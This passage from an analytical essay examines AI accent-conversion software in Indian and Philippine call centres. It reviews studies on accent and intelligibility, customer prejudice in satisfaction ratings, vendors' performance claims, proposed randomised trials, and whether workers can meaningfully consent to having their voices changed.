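The table omits minus signs, but stronger accents went with speech that was harder to understand and fewer words understood correctly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Even for the listener with the highest correlation in the last row, accent ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in words understood.

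The link is weak partly because the Mandarin speakers were proficient enough to study at a Canadian university. Most clips scored above 90%, which left little variation for accent to explain. The link might have been closer among beginners. But the basic pattern has held up elsewhere. FORRT's entry for the 1995 study lists one replication, by Huensch and Nagle with learners of Spanish, as successful.

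### Strong accents that listeners transcribe correctly

Munro and Derwing also counted the speakers' errors, which helps to explain how an accent can be strong and the words still clear. They called an error "phonetic" if the listener could tell which sound the speaker intended but it sounded non-native. The "t" that many Indian speakers make with the tongue curled back would usually count as a phonetic error under their definition. Clips with more phonetic errors got stronger accent ratings from 13 of the 18 listeners, but phonetic errors were not associated with fewer words understood for any of them.

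"Phonemic" errors, in which the speaker drops a sound, adds one or produces a different English sound, did more harm. They were associated with lower intelligibility for five listeners and lower comprehensibility for eight. In later research, Munro and Derwing found that confusing two sounds does more harm when many pairs of words differ only in those sounds. They also cite Hahn's finding that speech is harder to understand when the speaker stresses the wrong word or uses a monotone.

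Software that replaces every non-native sound will therefore change many sounds without making speech easier to understand. It may also miss changes that would help. PHONOS, for example, is trained on recordings that keep the Indian speaker's timing, so any difficulty caused by rhythm may remain after conversion.

People can also become easier to understand without losing their accents. In the same volume, French, Gagné and Collins followed French-speaking secondary-school students who had taken a five-month intensive English course. Four years later, listeners found these students more fluent and easier to understand than students who had not taken the course, but rated the two groups' accents about the same.

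Evidence on Indian English is closer to the call-centre case. Kutlu, Tiv and colleagues (2022), in *Does race impact speech perception?*, tested about 50 students, half in Gainesville, Florida, and half in Montreal. The students transcribed short sentences in American, British and Indian English while looking at a photograph of a white or South Asian woman. They later rated the accents from 1 to 9. When they saw a white face, they rated the Indian accent at 7.2 in Gainesville and 7.8 in Montreal, yet correctly transcribed 96% and 98% of the main words through noise louder than the speech.

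These figures probably overstate how well listeners understand the average worker. The researchers kept only recordings that another group of students had transcribed with at least 85% accuracy, and half the sentences were easy to guess, such as "The color of a lemon is yellow". Still, listeners caught nearly every word of speech that scored above 7 for accent. Montreal students also gave British English about 6.4 for accent but transcribed 98% of it, and few companies would consider converting a British accent because of that score.

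### When listening takes more effort

A listener can transcribe two sentences correctly and still work harder to understand one of them, so transcription can miss that extra effort. Munro and Derwing found in another 1995 study that people generally took longer to process non-native speech than native speech. A customer who has to concentrate hard for ten minutes has a fair complaint even if she never mishears a word.

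Attitudes can also influence ratings of effort. The *Research Summary* from CASLS, a language-teaching centre at the University of Oregon, describes a 2017 study of university staff. Lecturers could accurately transcribe what international students said after one hearing, but about 38% of the lecturers thought the students were not ready for university study. Difficulty catching the words was apparently not the reason, though the lecturers may have had others, since readiness involves more than pronunciation.

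In *Comprehension under threat*, Shum, Tse and Wright (2026) tested directly whether listeners' attitudes affect how hard they find an accent to understand. They played recordings to 691 Cantonese-speaking students in Hong Kong and asked how threatened the students felt by people from mainland China. Students who felt more threatened rated Cantonese spoken with a mainland accent as harder to understand. Feeling threatened made no difference to their ratings of Putonghua, the mainland's standard language, when Hong Kong people spoke it with a Cantonese accent.

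The students did not transcribe anything, so some of them may have understood less. The study also cannot show that feeling threatened caused the low ratings, since people who struggle to follow a group's speech may come to resent the group. Shum and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. Listeners heard positive or negative comments about non-native speakers before rating accent and comprehensibility. Older listeners gave more favourable ratings after positive comments than after negative ones, while younger listeners gave favourable ratings either way.

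### One recording with different faces

Listeners' expectations can affect how strong an accent they hear. For *Nonlanguage factors affecting undergraduates' judgments* (1992), Donald Rubin played American undergraduates a short lecture recorded in standard American English and showed them a photograph of the supposed speaker. Some saw a white instructor and others an Asian one. Students who saw the Asian instructor heard a stronger accent, although the recording was the same. They also tended to do worse at filling in words missing from a text of the lecture, but this difference was not statistically significant.

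Rubin attributed the result to prejudice, arguing that students expected not to understand an Asian instructor and so listened less well. He and Okim Kang later named the effect "reverse linguistic stereotyping", because listeners distort what they hear to fit the speaker's group. In ordinary linguistic stereotyping, as in the landlord study, listeners start from the speech and judge the speaker by it.

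Kevin McGowan suggested another explanation in *Social Expectation Improves Speech Perception in Noise* (2015). Rubin's students may have expected a Chinese accent and been confused when they heard an American one. McGowan therefore played Chinese-accented sentences, mixed with the babble of other voices, to students who saw a Chinese face, a white face or a plain silhouette. Students who saw the Chinese face identified more of the sentences' final words than those who saw the white face. They should have identified fewer if prejudice made people listen less well.

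Results for the silhouette fell between those for the Chinese and white faces and did not differ significantly from those for the Chinese face, so they did not show whether the Chinese face helped or the white face hindered. According to Kutlu and colleagues' summary, Babel and Russell (2015) found that Canadian English was harder to understand with an Asian face than with a white one. That finding fits McGowan's explanation if listeners expected a foreign accent, but it also fits Rubin's. The expectation would have been unreliable around Vancouver, where nearly half the population identify as a visible minority, as *Adaptation to Social-Linguistic Associations in Audio-Visual Speech* points out.

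Kutlu and colleagues found that in Gainesville, accuracy for Indian English fell from 96% with a white face to 83% with a South Asian one. Mismatch alone cannot explain this, because a South Asian face matches an Indian accent and should have helped on McGowan's account. Accuracy for American English barely changed, from 98% with a white face to 97% with a South Asian one, although the latter pair was mismatched. In Montreal, the face made almost no difference for any of the three accents. The researchers connect the difference between the cities with everyday experience of several languages, but comparing two groups of students in two cities cannot establish the reason.

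Other studies have found little or no effect. In *Social Priming*, McLaughlin and Van Engen (2024) tried to replicate McGowan's finding with Mandarin and Arabic accents, but matching faces did not help listeners with either. *Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development* reports that the speaker's apparent race changed neither transcription nor accent ratings. In *Does seeing an Asian face make speech sound more accented?* (Zheng and Samuel, 2017), still photographs changed accent ratings as they had in Rubin's experiment, but the effect largely disappeared when listeners watched dubbed videos.

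Expectations can therefore change how accented a voice seems, and sometimes how many words people catch, but neither effect is reliable enough to assume on a given call. A customer on the telephone can't see the worker, but his accent, his name or a remark about the weather may tell her where he is. If the Gainesville result carries over to the telephone, some customers would understand a converted voice better because they no longer think they are talking to an Indian. The improvement would be real, but it would come from removing a sign of who the worker is.

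### How listeners adapt to an accent

Difficulty with an unfamiliar accent often fades quickly. Constance Clarke and Merrill Garrett showed this in 2004 by measuring how fast people responded to a word on a screen after hearing a sentence. English speakers were slower at first with Spanish- and Chinese-accented sentences than with native ones, but the gap shrank within a minute of listening, in some cases after two to four sentences.

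On a six-minute support call, speech may therefore be hardest to understand in the opening exchange, when the worker asks for an account number and the customer explains her problem. But a minute's practice does not make every word clear, and response times measure how quickly people process speech, not how accurately they understand it.

Hearing several accented speakers helps listeners understand speakers they have not heard before. Kutlu and colleagues describe a study by Bradlow and Bent (2008) in which practice with multiple Chinese-accented speakers helped listeners form a general sense of the accent that they could apply to other voices. Baese-Berk and colleagues (2013) trained listeners with speakers from different language backgrounds and found that the benefit carried over to speakers who were not in the training. Customers get some of this practice because they usually reach a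 different worker each time they call, and accent conversion takes it away.

Longer experience with an accent also helps listeners understand it. In McGowan's experiment, Chinese American students who had grown up around Mandarin speakers transcribed the Chinese-accented sentences more accurately than students with little such experience, whichever picture they saw.

Listeners adapt to an accent less steadily in conversation than in a listening exercise. In a study in Levis and colleagues' volume, Trofimovich and colleagues had pairs of students, all speaking English as a second language, do three tasks together and rate how easy their partner was to understand every two or three minutes. The ratings started high, dropped, and rose again by the end. A customer may likewise understand a worker's greeting easily but have trouble following his explanation of how the network calculates roaming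 charges.

### Noise, telephone lines and hearing loss

In McGowan's trial runs with clean recordings, listeners transcribed the Chinese-accented speaker so well that the pictures could not make a difference. He therefore added babble noise 4 decibels louder than the speech, or about two and a half times its power.

His listeners were also about 19% more accurate when the rest of the sentence helped them predict the final word. Support calls are full of words that listeners can't predict this way, such as surnames, dates, reference codes and sums of money, so a customer can follow an explanation and still write down the wrong amount.

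Call centres are noisy, and traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f". Hearing loss in later life also usually begins with the high frequencies. An older customer on an ordinary line may therefore miss consonants from any speaker, and an unfamiliar vowel makes it harder for her to guess the word. Munro and Derwing's students had normal hearing and listened over good equipment in a quiet room, so their results are a poor guide to how well she would understand accented speech.

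Some of this difficulty has nothing to do with accent, and cleaner audio may fix it. Teleperformance installed accent conversion together with noise cancellation, so it could not tell which of the two had helped simply by comparing calls from before and after.

### Testing converted speech on people

The TokAN and PHONOS teams counted wrong words with speech recognisers, but an employer cannot tell from those counts how many words a customer will catch. Unlike a recogniser, a customer can get used to a worker's speech during a call and use what they know about their bill to work out unclear words.

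A converter may also have fewer errors to correct for human listeners than for speech recognisers. In Kutlu and colleagues' study, students missed only 2% to 4% of the main words in Indian English in heavy noise when they saw a white face. The recognisers got far more words wrong in unconverted Indian speech, though the tests used different speakers and sentences.

A company could settle the matter for its own workers with a transcription test. It would record real calls, with everyone's permission, and keep both the original speech and the live converted output. Both versions would go through the same noise cancellation and kind of telephone line. People with no stake in the product would run the test on listeners who resemble the company's customers, including older people, people with hearing loss and people who speak Indian English themselves. Each listener would hear a given sentence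 in only one version and write down what the worker said.

The test sentences should include many amounts, names and dates, and testers should count mistakes in those separately. They should also compare the first minute of a call with later minutes, because a benefit that disappears once the customer has adjusted matters less than one that lasts. To measure effort, they could time how quickly listeners answer a simple question about what they heard, since listeners' attitudes can bias a response time less easily than a rating. Testers should tell some listeners to the converted version that the worker is in India and that software has changed his accent. If those listeners understand less than listeners who don't know, part of the benefit comes from what customers believe about the worker.

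Results for each worker matter more than the average. Suppose listeners catch 70% of one worker's words and 98% of the words of each of three others. After accent conversion, they catch 90% of the first worker's words and 96% of the others'. The average rises from 91% to 94.5%, although three of the four workers have become slightly harder to understand. It would be sensible to offer the software only to the first worker.

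Accent conversion helps customers understand a worker if they get more words right, or answer faster without making more mistakes. If they only rate the voice as less accented, more pleasant or easier to follow, the company has shown only that they prefer it. The company should run the same test on cheaper remedies, such as noise cancellation alone or a text message confirming an amount mentioned in the call.

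## What customer satisfaction scores measure

When the customer in Ohio hangs up, she may get a text message asking her to rate from 0 to 10 how likely she is to recommend the network. Her satisfaction score is a single number that can reflect whether the worker removed the charge, how long she waited, what she thinks of the network's prices and how she felt about the worker's accent.

Many companies convert the answers into a Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of customers who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Customers who answer 7 or 8 count only towards the total number of respondents. The score runs from −100 to 100.

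The employer links each customer's answer to the worker who took the call, and may use it to set his pay and shifts. It also looks at answers across a whole team when deciding whether accent conversion is worth the money. If customers mark a worker down for his accent, he can lose income, and his low score also gives the employer a reason to change his voice.

A small change in a rating can affect a worker. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of 25 restaurants in an American chain, where managers judged servers by the same 0-to-10 question. The median server averaged 8.75. A median server whose average fell by 0.1 dropped from the 50th percentile to the 42nd and was more likely to lose shifts.

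The researchers analysed 259,281 surveys and controlled for experience, speed, sales and workload. White women and minority servers of both sexes still scored 1.0% to 1.3% lower than white men, a gap of about 0.1 at the median score. The researchers inferred race and gender from names and had no record of accents, so part of the gap may be a reaction to how some servers spoke.

### Calls that end badly

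Customers seem to mark down a disfavoured accent only on some calls. *You Lost Me At Hello* (Wang, Arndt and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies of calls to a bank's call centre, comparing American, Indian and British accents and calls that ended well or badly for the customer. American customers rated workers with an Indian accent lower than workers with an American one only when the call ended badly. Workers with a British accent got higher satisfaction ratings than those with an American accent after a good outcome but not after a bad one, according to Newswire's *How and When Accent-Based Biases Are Expressed and Suppressed*.

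Wang and colleagues based their study on the justification-suppression model, which Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman proposed in 2003. White and Crandall (2022) describe its four parts as genuine prejudice, suppression, justification and expression. Suppose a customer feels some dislike when she hears an Indian accent. She thinks it would be wrong to act on this, so she suppresses it. If the worker refunds her money, she rates him as she would anyone else. If he refuses, she has a respectable reason to be annoyed. She gives him a 3, where an American who refused her would have got a 5, and she can tell herself that the refusal explains the whole score.

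The bad outcome also puts her in a worse mood, which makes the dislike harder to suppress. Wang and colleagues found that both the excuse and the mood contributed.

A call-centre worker often has no control over the outcome of a call, because the client firm decides who gets a refund. Suppose a worker's accent lowers his score by 10 points on each call in which he has to refuse something, and has no effect on other calls. If he refuses one customer in ten, his accent lowers his average by 1 point. If his employer moves him to the complaints line, where he refuses half the customers, it lowers his average by 5 points. Newswire notes that companies may be tempted to send unpleasant tasks to call centres abroad, which would give workers with disfavoured accents more of the calls that lower their scores most.

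Wang and colleagues also found that accent mattered less when customers knew how often calls like theirs ended well. A customer who knows that the bank turns down most requests like hers has less reason to blame the employee who tells her no.

Other service studies have had mixed results. *The Influence of Employee Accent on Customer Participation in Services* (Bourdin, Sichtmann and Davvetas, 2023) summarises several of them. In a 2008 study, Americans rated call-centre workers as worse at solving problems when an Indian accent suggested that the call centre was abroad. In a 2012 study of German call centres, customers' satisfaction depended more on how much the worker seemed to care about their needs than on whether the worker had a Polish or Turkish accent. In an Australian hotel study, an Indian accent alone did not affect the employee's credibility, but it did in combination with the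 customer's mood, which fits Wang and colleagues' account.

### Customers who cooperate less

Prejudice may also contribute to the bad outcome, because a customer may volunteer less to a worker whose accent she dislikes. For example, she may not mention that she drove through Canada last month, a detail that could help the worker trace an unfamiliar charge.

Bourdin and colleagues tested this kind of cooperation in four experiments with 1,027 Austrians. In one, people imagined applying for a mortgage and listened to a bank adviser with a local, Serbian or French accent, all performed by the same actor. They then rated how willing they were to make more effort than the bank required. Average willingness was 5.80 out of 7 for the local accent, 5.93 for the French one and 5.02 for the Serbian one. Listeners found the French accent at least as foreign as the Serbian one but liked it about as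 much as their own, so foreignness alone does not explain the result.

The last experiment measured behaviour. The researchers offered 153 people a real guided meditation and asked them to describe their emotional state beforehand, supposedly so the trainer could tailor the session. People typed an average of 39 characters for a trainer with a local accent, 43 for a French accent and 27 for a Serbian accent.

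In two of the other experiments, the accent still made a difference after the researchers controlled for whether listeners found the employee easy to understand. They measured this with a single rating, which did not test how many words people caught, but few listeners are likely to have had trouble following a professional actor reading a one-minute script.

Bourdin and colleagues also conclude that a disliked accent makes customers less willing to do things the service requires, such as giving necessary information, and more eager to use a self-service machine. The evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment that tested it, set at an airline desk, willingness to do required tasks averaged 5.90 with the Serbian accent and 5.96 with the local one. The accent had no statistically significant total effect on willingness to do these tasks or to use self-service. The conclusion rests on an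 indirect link, in which the accent lowered people's opinion of the employee and people with a lower opinion were less cooperative. These results do not support Davvetas's claim, in *The good, the bad, and the local*, that some customers will sacrifice service quality to avoid such an employee.

If customers on support calls also hold back information because of a worker's accent, prejudice can affect measures that managers treat as objective. A worker who is told less takes longer to find the problem, or fails to find it, which gives the customer a reason to rate him low. His handle time and share of problems solved would both look worse, although he did his job as well as anyone could with the information he had. Hiding his accent could then improve the service itself, because the customer would tell him more.

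### How an employer passes on its customers' prejudice

An employer with no opinion about accents can still end up paying some workers less because of them if it ties pay to customer ratings, even when it applies the same formula to everyone.

*Discriminating Tastes* (Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues, 2016; published in *Policy & Internet* in 2017) traced how this could happen at Uber, using company policies, interviews with drivers and posts on drivers' forums. Passengers rated each trip from one to five stars, and Uber usually averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips. Drivers whose average fell below a local target, typically about 4.6, risked suspension or dismissal. Uber also offered some drivers guaranteed hourly pay, for example $22, if they kept a high rating during those hours.

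With a target of 4.6, a few hostile passengers can pull a driver's average below it. Suppose 7 passengers in 100 give a driver one star for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong turn, and the rest give him five. His average is 4.72. If another 4 in 100 give him one star because of his accent, it falls to 4.56 and he may lose his work, even if nobody at Uber knows or cares how he speaks.

Rosenblat and colleagues could not show how often this happened because they had no access to Uber's ratings. Citing research on other online markets and on managers' evaluations of staff, they argued that bias was likely. They found that drivers blamed low ratings on things they could not control, including faulty navigation and surge pricing (higher fares when demand is high). In some markets, Uber told drivers that it would ignore ratings from trips with high surge prices. A call centre could similarly leave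 out ratings from calls in which the client firm's rules forced the worker to refuse a request.

Botelho, Jun and colleagues had data on customers' ratings, which Rosenblat and colleagues lacked. In *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* (*Nature*, 2025), they used nearly 70,000 observations from a platform on which customers hire people for jobs in the home. The platform used customers' ratings to calculate pay. Under a five-star scale, customers were less likely to give five stars to non-white workers, who earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned.

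The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without advance notice. Afterwards the researchers no longer found racial gaps in ratings or income. They think the stars had let a satisfied customer give one worker five stars and another four while considering both ratings good. Rice Business reports that 85% of customers on the platform gave five stars, so a four was a poor score. With only two choices, the same customer would give both workers a thumbs-up.

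Other changes on the platform could affect a comparison of ratings before and after the switch from stars to thumbs, so preregistered online experiments strengthened the evidence. People who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower star ratings, but this attitude influenced their ratings less when they used thumbs. Keeping the stars but telling people to consider only whether the work was good or bad also helped. The British lawyers who disregarded candidates' accents had a similar task.

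The platform study found bias against workers who had done well, whereas Wang and colleagues found bias only after bad outcomes. A sample of nearly 70,000 can reveal a gap too small for a laboratory study to detect. Customers may also not hold back a four-star rating, because it doesn't feel like an insult.

Botelho and colleagues studied men who worked in customers' homes and compared them by race. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale might help less in a call centre. If a worker refuses a customer a refund and his accent tips her from mild approval to disapproval, a thumbs scale records the largest difference it can, where a star scale would record a difference of one or two stars. An employer would have to test the thumbs scale on its own calls, which would cost little and would not require any worker to change his voice.

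### What vendors claim

Companies that sell or use accent conversion report large improvements in customer satisfaction. These figures depend on what the company compared, whether it assigned the software at random, and what else changed at the same time. There appears to be no published independent randomised trial of accent conversion on real customer calls, so buyers have only the companies' own figures.

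Sanas claims that its software improves understanding by 31% and customer satisfaction by 21%, according to an article critical of the technology by Help Scout, a customer-service software company. The percentages come without a starting level, a number of calls or a comparison group. It is also unclear whether "understanding" means that customers got more words right or felt they understood more.

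Krisp (2025) gives more detail in a case study of Arrivia, a travel company. Twenty workers in India who sold cruises spent 30 days without accent conversion and then 90 days with it on every call. Krisp reports that the Net Promoter Score rose by 99%, sales conversion rose by 26.1% and handle time fell by 4.4%. Krisp mentions no comparison group without the software during the same months, so the gains could be partly due to the cruise season, a special offer or the workers' growing experience.

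Krisp's reported 99% rise in Net Promoter Score is less impressive than it sounds, because the percentage depends on the starting score, which Krisp does not give. A 10-point gain is a 100% rise from a score of 10 but a 20% rise from a score of 50. Krisp attributes the rise to a 10.4% shift in customers' likelihood to recommend the company.

The workers used Krisp's preset voices, which replace their own voices as well as their accents, although Krisp writes that only the accent changed. Customers may have preferred the new voices for reasons unrelated to accent, and the results may not apply to the version that keeps the worker's voice.

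TTEC is an American outsourcing company that works with Krisp. Datamark's *Accent Neutralization in BPO* reports that TTEC's Net Promoter Score rose from 74 to 85 after it installed Krisp's accent conversion, and that mentions of a language barrier fell by 54%. Datamark, which also runs call centres and uses Krisp's software, does not describe a comparison group or say how TTEC chose the workers.

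TTEC's *Voice enhancement lifts NPS 9% for major health group* also reports a gain, from 75.9 to 82.7, after software removed background noise without changing anyone's accent. That is nearly 7 points, compared with 11 for accent conversion. The two results may come from different clients, so the difference between them would not measure the effect of changing the accent. But the noise-cancellation result suggests that removing background noise can produce a large gain by itself.

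Coaching can have the same effect. Datamark writes that accent conversion works much better for workers with advanced English who speak at a measured pace, and it recommends training workers to slow down. Customers may find a slower speaker easier to follow even without the software.

The gain reported in Teleperformance's *A consumer electronics leader delivers a 26% improvement in NPS* may partly reflect how workers were selected. An audit first identified workers whose scores seemed to suffer because of their accents. If these were the workers who got the software, their scores would probably have risen without it because of regression to the mean. A worker with only ten surveys a month can score badly in March because of three angry customers, then return to normal in April without doing anything differently. Teleperformance also reports that calls became 11% shorter, but this project,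 too, aimed to reduce background noise, which may have contributed.

*AI Accent Conversion for Call Centers Improving Live Customer Conversations*, from the vendor Omind, warns that shorter calls may result from the season, a new script or a change in staffing rather than the software. It advises companies not to quote a percentage improvement until they have evidence that the software caused it.

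Better trials are feasible, because researchers have run them on other AI tools for customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) compared Alibaba service workers who had an AI tool with a control group, using more than 2.5 million chats and 390,000 customer ratings. *Better than Human* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study of phone calls to people who were late in repaying loans, included a randomised experiment. A company that wants all its workers to have a tool can introduce it in stages and compare those who have it with those still waiting. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used a staged introduction to study an AI assistant among 5,179 support workers.

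### Splitting a 10-point gain

Suppose an employer installs accent conversion and the share of satisfied customers rises from 70% to 80%. Part of the gain may come from customers understanding the worker more easily, and part from prejudiced customers treating the worker better because they no longer hear an Indian accent. Some may also be a novelty effect, since workers in a pilot get extra attention from managers and may try harder for a few weeks.

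A trial could separate these effects by having the software switch accent conversion on or off at random for each call. According to Datamark, workers hear their own voice unaltered, so those who agreed to take part would not know which calls the software converted. On a random half of the calls, a recorded message would tell the customer that the worker is in India and that software is making the call clearer. Noise cancellation would stay on for all these calls, so the message would be true even when accent conversion was off. A separate group of workers, also chosen at random, would continue without the software or the extra attention.

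The results might look like this:

| Workers | Message about India | Accent conversion | Satisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the trial | No | Not installed | 70% |
| In the trial | No | Off | 72% |
| In the trial | No | On | 80% |
| In the trial | Yes | Off | 70% |
| In the trial | Yes | On | 73% |

Even with accent conversion off, workers in the trial scored 72% on customer satisfaction, 2 percentage points higher than workers outside the trial. This difference comes from taking part in the trial. If it fades over several months, it was a novelty effect. If it lasts, the cause is more likely to be something like better coaching.

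Turning on the conversion added 8 points when customers heard no message, but only 3 when they knew that the worker was in India. The 3 points are an estimate of the gain from better understanding, since clearer speech should help customers wherever they think the worker is. The other 5 are an estimate of the gain from avoiding customers' prejudice. The employer's 10 points would then consist of 2 from novelty, 3 from better understanding and 5 from avoiding prejudice.

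The last two estimates could be wrong in either direction. Customers who know that the worker is in India may still prefer an American-sounding voice, so some of the 3 points may be due to prejudice. If the message makes the worker harder to follow, as a South Asian face did for the Gainesville students, then difficulty understanding the worker accounts for some of the 5 points. To check, the employer could ask a sample of customers to repeat the amount or date the worker gave them. If conversion does not make their answers more accurate or quicker, better understanding is unlikely to explain the 3 points.

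Wang and colleagues' findings suggest another way to check whether the software raises scores by reducing the effect of prejudice. If it does, scores should rise most on calls in which the customer doesn't get what she wants. Accent conversion may itself change how calls turn out, so the employer should sort calls by something the worker can't influence, such as whether the client firm's rules allow a refund. If most of the gain comes from customers whose requests the rules don't allow, prejudice is the likelier explanation. The trial can't settle the moral question of whether satisfaction of that kind should count in the software's favour.

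The trial would have to be much larger than a 20-worker pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two effects of conversion, the employer would need about 2,400 completed surveys in each of the four trial conditions. If 18% of customers respond, as in the restaurant study, that requires about 54,000 calls in total. A call centre with 1,000 workers, each taking 40 calls a day, would handle that many within two days. The trial would need to run longer mainly to see whether the novelty wears off.

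## Whether workers freely agree to the change

An employer has to ask its workers whether they want customers to hear them in a different accent, because it can't learn this from satisfaction scores. Sociologists were interviewing Indian call-centre workers about this in the 2000s, when workers had to make themselves sound Western without software.

### Accents and names before the software

In *Who's On the Line?*, Poster (2007) studied three call centres in India that served American companies and interviewed more than eighty people. Employers asked workers to take on another nationality as part of the job, a strategy she called "national identity management". Workers responded in many ways, and Poster did not find the uniform Americanisation that some theories of globalisation had predicted.

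Workers could see both benefits and drawbacks in the same practices. For *Aesthetic and emotional labour through stigma*, Nath (2011) interviewed 77 workers in Bangalore about changing their accents, using Western names and hiding where they were. These practices could calm customers and help workers meet their targets, but they could also leave workers stressed, unsure of their role and alienated from the job.

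Abuse from customers was a large part of the reason workers accepted new names and accents. *Invisible bodies and disembodied voices?* (Rajan-Rankin, 2017) reports on 38 interviews at two Indian outsourcing companies, 22 of them with workers who took calls. One worker said customers made abusive remarks such as "You Indians!" almost daily, and that a new name and accent helped "so we can get on with the job". Much of the anger was about jobs moving to India, so customers were treating the accent as a sign of where the worker was.

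Workers had some say in the details. One asked to be called Jamie Foxx, after the actor. His trainer refused because customers might think it was a prank call, so he became Damien Foxx. But the client firms mostly decided how much workers had to hide. Most clients of the company near Delhi wanted only a partial disguise, while clients of the one in Hyderabad often wanted a complete one.

The sociologist A. Aneesh, who went through the training himself, spent four months working in a call centre, according to UWM's *With overnight shifts and neutral accents, call centers provide insight*. In *Imperial Neutrality*, he describes thirteen trainees who sang together during breaks but were visibly distressed in class, where they tried to suppress the speech they had grown up with. He writes that correcting an Indian's Hindi may earn respect, but correcting his English is likely to humiliate him,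 because English is a measure of success and class.

In *Learning racial hierarchies*, Mirchandani (2012) examined the training material and concluded that communication classes taught workers their place in social and economic hierarchies. The classes also helped them cope with abusive customers. Mirchandani argued that workers needed regulations to protect them from the abuse.

### Workers who have used the software

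Independent testimony about accent conversion is scarce. The fullest example comes from Kartikeya Kumar, a 29-year-old Teleperformance worker in Gurgaon, interviewed for The Washington Post's *Indian call centres are using AI to sound American* (2025). For three years he hesitated before answering calls, and he tried to lose his accent by copying dialogue from Marvel films and singing Metallica songs. His employer installed the software in 2023, and customers no longer know where he is. "If it makes the caller happy, it makes me happy, too," he said. His account calls for some caution because he was discussing his employer's tool while still working there. But his relief is consistent with what workers told sociologists before the software existed.

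Akhilesh Agarwal, who had worked in a Bangalore call centre for two years and hated it, told The Times that the software favours American and British accents over Indian ones. According to Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*, he doubted that anyone would neutralise a Scottish or Irish accent. Nothing indicates that he had used the software. The UCLA Initiative to Study Hate has a project on Sanas that includes interviews with workers and developers, which may provide better evidence.

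Periatt (2026), writing for the vendor Sanas in *What Agents Actually Think About Accent Translation Technology*, reports that more than 97% of workers keep the software on when they have a choice. She does not say how many workers or call centres this figure covers, or how employers offered the choice. If the software was on by default, some workers may simply have left it on. The figure also excludes workers whose employers offered no choice.

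The workers whom Periatt quotes are enthusiastic. Jay, in the Philippines, recalls that customers' requests for American staff "made me feel like I was not useful in my work". In McCann (2025), *You Can Change Your Agent’s Accents Using AI, but Should You?*, Krisp's chief executive, Davit Baghdasaryan, also reports that users feel less stressed and more confident. Both companies choose which comments to pass on, so the comments are evidence that some workers value the tool, but not of how many do.

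Periatt also points to Trajector, a company in the Philippines where only 0.8% of workers leave each month, compared with an industry norm of 5% to 10%. Over a year, about 9% of staff leave instead of roughly half or more. However, Trajector built its operation around hiring in rural areas as well as Sanas. People may stay because they like the job or because there are few other jobs nearby.

### What workers stand to gain

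Sanas's founders trace the company to a friend from Stanford who went home to Nicaragua and took a job in a call centre. Fisher (2025) writes in *Can You Understand Me Now?*, a post sponsored by Sanas, that the friend solved customers' technical problems but hated the work because callers kept complaining about his accent. Co-founder Shawn Zhang adds in Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'* that these complaints appeared in the friend's performance reviews and lowered his ratings and pay.

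The story helps sell the product, but the unfairness it describes is real if the friend did his job as well as Zhang says. Accent conversion could immediately make his reviews depend more on his work, whereas persuading thousands of customers to judge him fairly might take longer than his career.

A worker may care even more about being spared the insults. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Canada, thinks the software could protect workers from rudeness and make some of them less anxious. Employers can also protect workers in other ways. At the companies Rajan-Rankin studied, a worker could warn an abusive caller and hand the call to a team leader. An employer could also let him hang up, which would protect him without changing his voice, although he would have to hear the first insult.

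Conversion also spares workers the classes that Aneesh describes. Fisher argues that accent training takes away more of a person's identity than software does. This is persuasive if the worker would otherwise have to take training, but less so if the employer would otherwise have accepted the worker's accent. Training also gives workers a skill they can take to another call centre, while the software stays with the employer.

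The gain may be largest for people who could not get the job before. HFS Research, in a report favourable to Sanas, puts the increase in eligible recruits at 20% to 37% across India and the Philippines. Countries can also lose work over accents, as India did when the Philippines replaced it as the leading call-centre location, according to Oneindia's *AI Transforms India’s Call Centres, Creating Opportunity Amid Job Loss Fears*. But workers who already have these jobs will face more competition from these new recruits.

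### Conditions for valid consent

A worker's agreement justifies changing his accent only if he could reasonably have refused. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) uses a test that Planned Parenthood developed for sexual consent. Under this test, consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. "Specific" means that agreeing to one thing does not count as agreeing to another.

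The researchers held six focus groups with 15 people, including managers, lawyers, software developers and union organisers. Participants were asked to imagine an app that monitors workers to improve their wellbeing, which managers encourage but don't require them to use. They described how an employer's power could make refusal difficult even when the app is optional, and they wanted changes in workplace policy as well as in the app. Call-centre workers, who were not in the study, probably have less power to refuse than most of the participants.

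Requiring workers to be enthusiastic about accent conversion seems too strict. A worker can validly agree to wear a headset he finds mildly annoying, and he can validly agree to use this software even if it mildly annoys him too. The other conditions are harder to dismiss.

The worker doesn't hear his converted voice when he uses the software, so before deciding, he should be able to listen to recordings of himself with conversion on and off. He should also know how often the software garbles accents like his, since some research systems made Indian English less accurate. Zhang says Sanas usually begins with a 30-day pilot and training about the tool's purpose and expected results. A pilot is a good time for workers to decide, as long as they can still refuse when it ends.

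The worker also needs a real alternative to having his accent changed. Resigning is a poor one if he has rent to pay, but his employer could let him take calls in his own voice or move to email or chat support at the same pay.

Refusing the software should carry no penalty, including an indirect one. Periatt lists higher take-home pay, often tied to satisfaction scores, among the things workers care about. She offers this as an argument for the software, but it also implies that a worker who refuses may earn less, even if his manager never mentions the refusal.

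Finally, the worker needs to be able to change his mind. Periatt writes that workers have full control over the on/off switch. Zhang, from the same company, says that more choice is better for workers who want to opt out, but acknowledges that some clients prefer to deploy the software for everyone. If an employer does this and lets no one opt out, agreeing to the software is a condition of employment.

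Zhou Koval argues that deploying accent-changing AI for everyone is wrong because workers differ. One may see his accent as part of his heritage and feel uncomfortable having it erased, while another may feel anxious about his accent and more confident with it hidden. If the employer sets a single rule, whether it requires or forbids the change, it will go against what one of them wants.

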